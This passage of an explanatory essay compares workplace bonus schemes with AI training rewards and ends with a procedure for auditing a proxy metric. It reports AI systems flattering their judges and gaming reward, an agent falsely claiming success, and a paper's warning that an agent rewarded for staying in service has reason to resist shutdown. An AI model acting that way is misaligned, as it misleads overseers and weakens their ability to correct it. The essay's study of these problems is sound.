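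The model leaves out disagreement about how good the work was. A manager may reward friends, and employees may put effort into pleasing him that would be better spent on customers. He may also rate everyone generously, since he has to face the people he marks down and the bonuses usually come from the firm's money. *Subjectivity and the Weighting of Performance Measures* (Ittner, Larcker and Meyer, 2003) studied a financial services firm where superiors could choose how to weight the measures on a scorecard. The superiors put most of the weight on financial results, ignored some measures that predicted future performance, and changed the criteria from quarter to quarter. Many branch managers complained of favouritism and uncertainty. The firm eventually replaced the scheme with a bonus formula based only on revenue, which was open to the usual objections to paying on a proxy.

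In AI training, a person or another AI system can judge an answer as a whole. The AI being trained may then learn to flatter the judge, much as an employee might try to please the boss. Some AI judges now write a critique before giving a score, so that developers can inspect their reasons. Wang and colleagues warn that such a judge can reach the right score for unsound reasons, and describe training methods that also reward the judge for its reasoning, though someone then has to judge that reasoning.

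### Delayed rewards

Delaying bonuses is meant to deter a manager from saving money now and leaving before the machine breaks down. In the earlier example, cutting maintenance earned her £10,000 at once and cost her £15,000 only if she stayed. If the firm holds back her bonus for three years and bases it on the combined result, the cut loses her £5,000 even if she has left. The vesting studies support this approach, since investment fell when executives were about to be able to sell their equity. They also show its weakness, because every delayed reward eventually falls due, and harm that appears later costs the manager nothing. People also usually value money less if they must wait for it, and a breakdown after three years may be the successor's fault.

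*Incentive-Responsive Agents* proposes the same device for AI agents that work for one user over months. The agent builds up a reserve of computing resources, which it can use only if it stays in service. In the paper's simulation, removing the rewards for long service changed the return on resources by just 0.1 per cent. This was a weak test because the simulated agent already had enough reason to work. The paper also warns that an agent which gains from staying in service has a reason to resist being shut down.

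Some researchers limit how far ahead an AI system is trained to seek reward. Wang and colleagues mention a method called MONA, in which training rewards each step as it happens and an overseer's approval takes account of where the step is likely to lead. The system then gains nothing from preparing a trick that would work ten steps later, unless the overseer approves of the preparations. But it also has no reason to take a good step if the overseer can't see its value.

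### Separating the evaluator from the evaluated

If evaluators gain from a favourable result, their reports can't be trusted however accurate their instruments. The Gujarat trial dealt with this by changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors. A grade cap instead limits how generous the evaluator can be. New York took an approach closer to Gujarat's when it moved the marking of Regents exams out of the student's own school.

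AI training has a direct version of this problem. In *self-rewarding* methods, the same model writes the answers and scores them, which saves the expense of human raters. According to Wang and colleagues, a system trained only on its own scores often fails to become a reliable judge and needs external human preferences. Updating a separate judge during training helps it detect new exploits, but the judge and the system can also settle on the same shortcuts. Some researchers therefore train the judge specifically to resist the system's latest exploits.

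A separate model may also be less independent than a separate person, because two models that learned from similar text can share a blind spot even if they never interact. Golden questions can test an AI judge as well as a human rater, provided the answers don't come from a model with the same blind spot.

Another approach rewards a system separately for its performance on a task and for its honesty about how it did the task. After finishing, the system writes a confession, a report on whether it cheated, and the reward for honesty doesn't affect its task score. The system may still gain from cheating, but no longer from hiding it. Wang and colleagues write in their survey that systems trained this way reliably report their own cheating, which seems optimistic as a general claim. Whoever scores the confessions has to recognize cheating often enough that lying brings less reward than honesty.

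### Rewards as incomplete contracts

All these remedies leave gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function with an employment contract, which also can't cover every situation. They argue that employment works anyway because culture and law supply unwritten terms.

Notes on a talk by Gillian Hadfield, published by the Foresight Institute, give the example of carrying boxes across a room. A robot rewarded only for moving the boxes may knock over something in its way, because its designer can't list every possible obstacle. A person hired for the same job walks around the obstacle. Hadfield explains this with Adam Smith's idea that people ask themselves what an impartial spectator would think. If the worker breaks something anyway, the employer can complain, and a court can decide what the agreement implied.

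Trying to write a complete reward function is no more promising than trying to write a complete contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can connect a short instruction with the norms around it, as a worker does. Such a system would need to predict what the relevant community would accept, even in cases nobody has discussed. It would also need a reason to act on that prediction when the reward favours something else. Conscience helps give people that reason, as does the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit. A court can't usefully fine a robot, so the penalties would have to fall on its owner or developer, or be built into its training.

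The first requirement looks easier to meet than it did in 2019, because language models were trained on a great deal of text about what people consider acceptable. The second remains difficult. In Golechha and colleagues' experiment, the instructions did include the missing term, but the reward outweighed it. Human contracts are also less reliable than the analogy might suggest, as the Gujarat auditors showed.

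### Promising an AI agent a bonus

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* reports a test of whether an AI agent works harder when it is offered the terms of a job. The agent was given 60 office tasks, such as finding a time when everyone could meet or answering a question from several documents, and a program checked every answer. Half the runs used neutral instructions, and the other half used instructions that included the words "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success".

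The experiment also varied the resources. In half the runs, a small model had one attempt at each task. In the other half, a stronger model that was allowed more reasoning handled the more valuable tasks, and any failed task got a second attempt with feedback. Each of the four combinations covered all 60 tasks, for 240 runs in total.

| Instructions | Small model, one attempt | More resources and a retry |
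|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% correct | 100% correct |
| Bonus and job at stake | 87% correct | 100% correct |

The promise had no detectable effect. The difference between 90 and 87 per cent is two tasks, which could easily be chance. The threat of dismissal did not lead to much dishonesty either, with one false claim of success in 60 tasks where the small model worked alone. The extra resources improved the results at nearly five times the cost, but this is not evidence about motivation, because providing them is like replacing an employee with a more experienced one and letting her try again.

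The test was too small to rule out a modest effect, and only the 15 scheduling tasks left much room for improvement because the small model already solved almost all the others. More fundamentally, the agent had no bonus to receive and no job to lose. The experiment tested only a sentence about incentives, so a reward the system could actually use might still work. The paper also includes a simulation in which an unverified bonus barely changed the work done, and a third of the agent's claims of success were false with or without the bonus. But the researcher wrote the rules for how the simulated agent responds, including how often it attempts a false claim.

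Training rewards are a better comparison with pay, since they demonstrably change what AI systems do. Employees can respond to a bonus within a day of its announcement, but the evidence so far suggests that announcing a reward to an AI agent does little by itself, and that the developer has to build the reward into training, with all the risks described in the last section.

### Before rewarding a proxy

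These remedies suggest a short procedure for anyone about to reward a proxy:

1. Write down what the proxy omits.
2. Ask how someone could raise it without serving the goal. The people who will receive the reward usually know best.
3. Audit a random sample against the goal, starting before the reward does.
4. Decide in advance what finding would end the scheme.

A company that wants its customers' problems solved might pay support staff £2 for every ticket they close. The number of closed tickets doesn't measure how hard a problem was, whether the solution lasted, or any work that prevents tickets, such as correcting a confusing help page. Staff could raise the number by choosing easy tickets, splitting one complaint into three, or closing unsolved tickets so that customers have to open new ones.

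For the audit, someone whose pay doesn't depend on the number of closed tickets picks 200 of them at random each month and checks two weeks later whether each problem is still solved. If staff split one complaint into several tickets, the extra ones count as unsolved. Suppose staff closed 1,000 tickets a month before the bonus and 80 per cent passed, which makes 800 solved problems. After three months of the bonus, they close 1,300 a month and 70 per cent pass, which makes 910. The company is solving more problems despite the lower pass rate, but it would be solving fewer than before if the rate had dropped below about 62 per cent.

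The bonus costs £2,600 a month. If a solved problem is worth £65 to the company, the bonus must produce at least 40 more solved problems a month to pay for itself, so the company could agree to end it if the quarterly average falls below 840. With 600 audited tickets, the estimate of 910 has a margin of error of about 50, which is just precise enough for this decision, though a single month's audit would not be. The company might set a higher limit, because the number of customers with unsolved problems has nearly doubled and some of them will leave. It would learn more by giving the bonus to half its teams at random, since a change in the product could also alter how many tickets arrive and how hard they are.

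The company should keep the audit results out of individual pay, at least at first, or staff will have a reason to press customers for favourable answers. It should also set the limit before the first results arrive and give the decision to someone other than the manager who introduced the bonus, because by then that manager may be reporting 30 per cent more closed tickets as an achievement.
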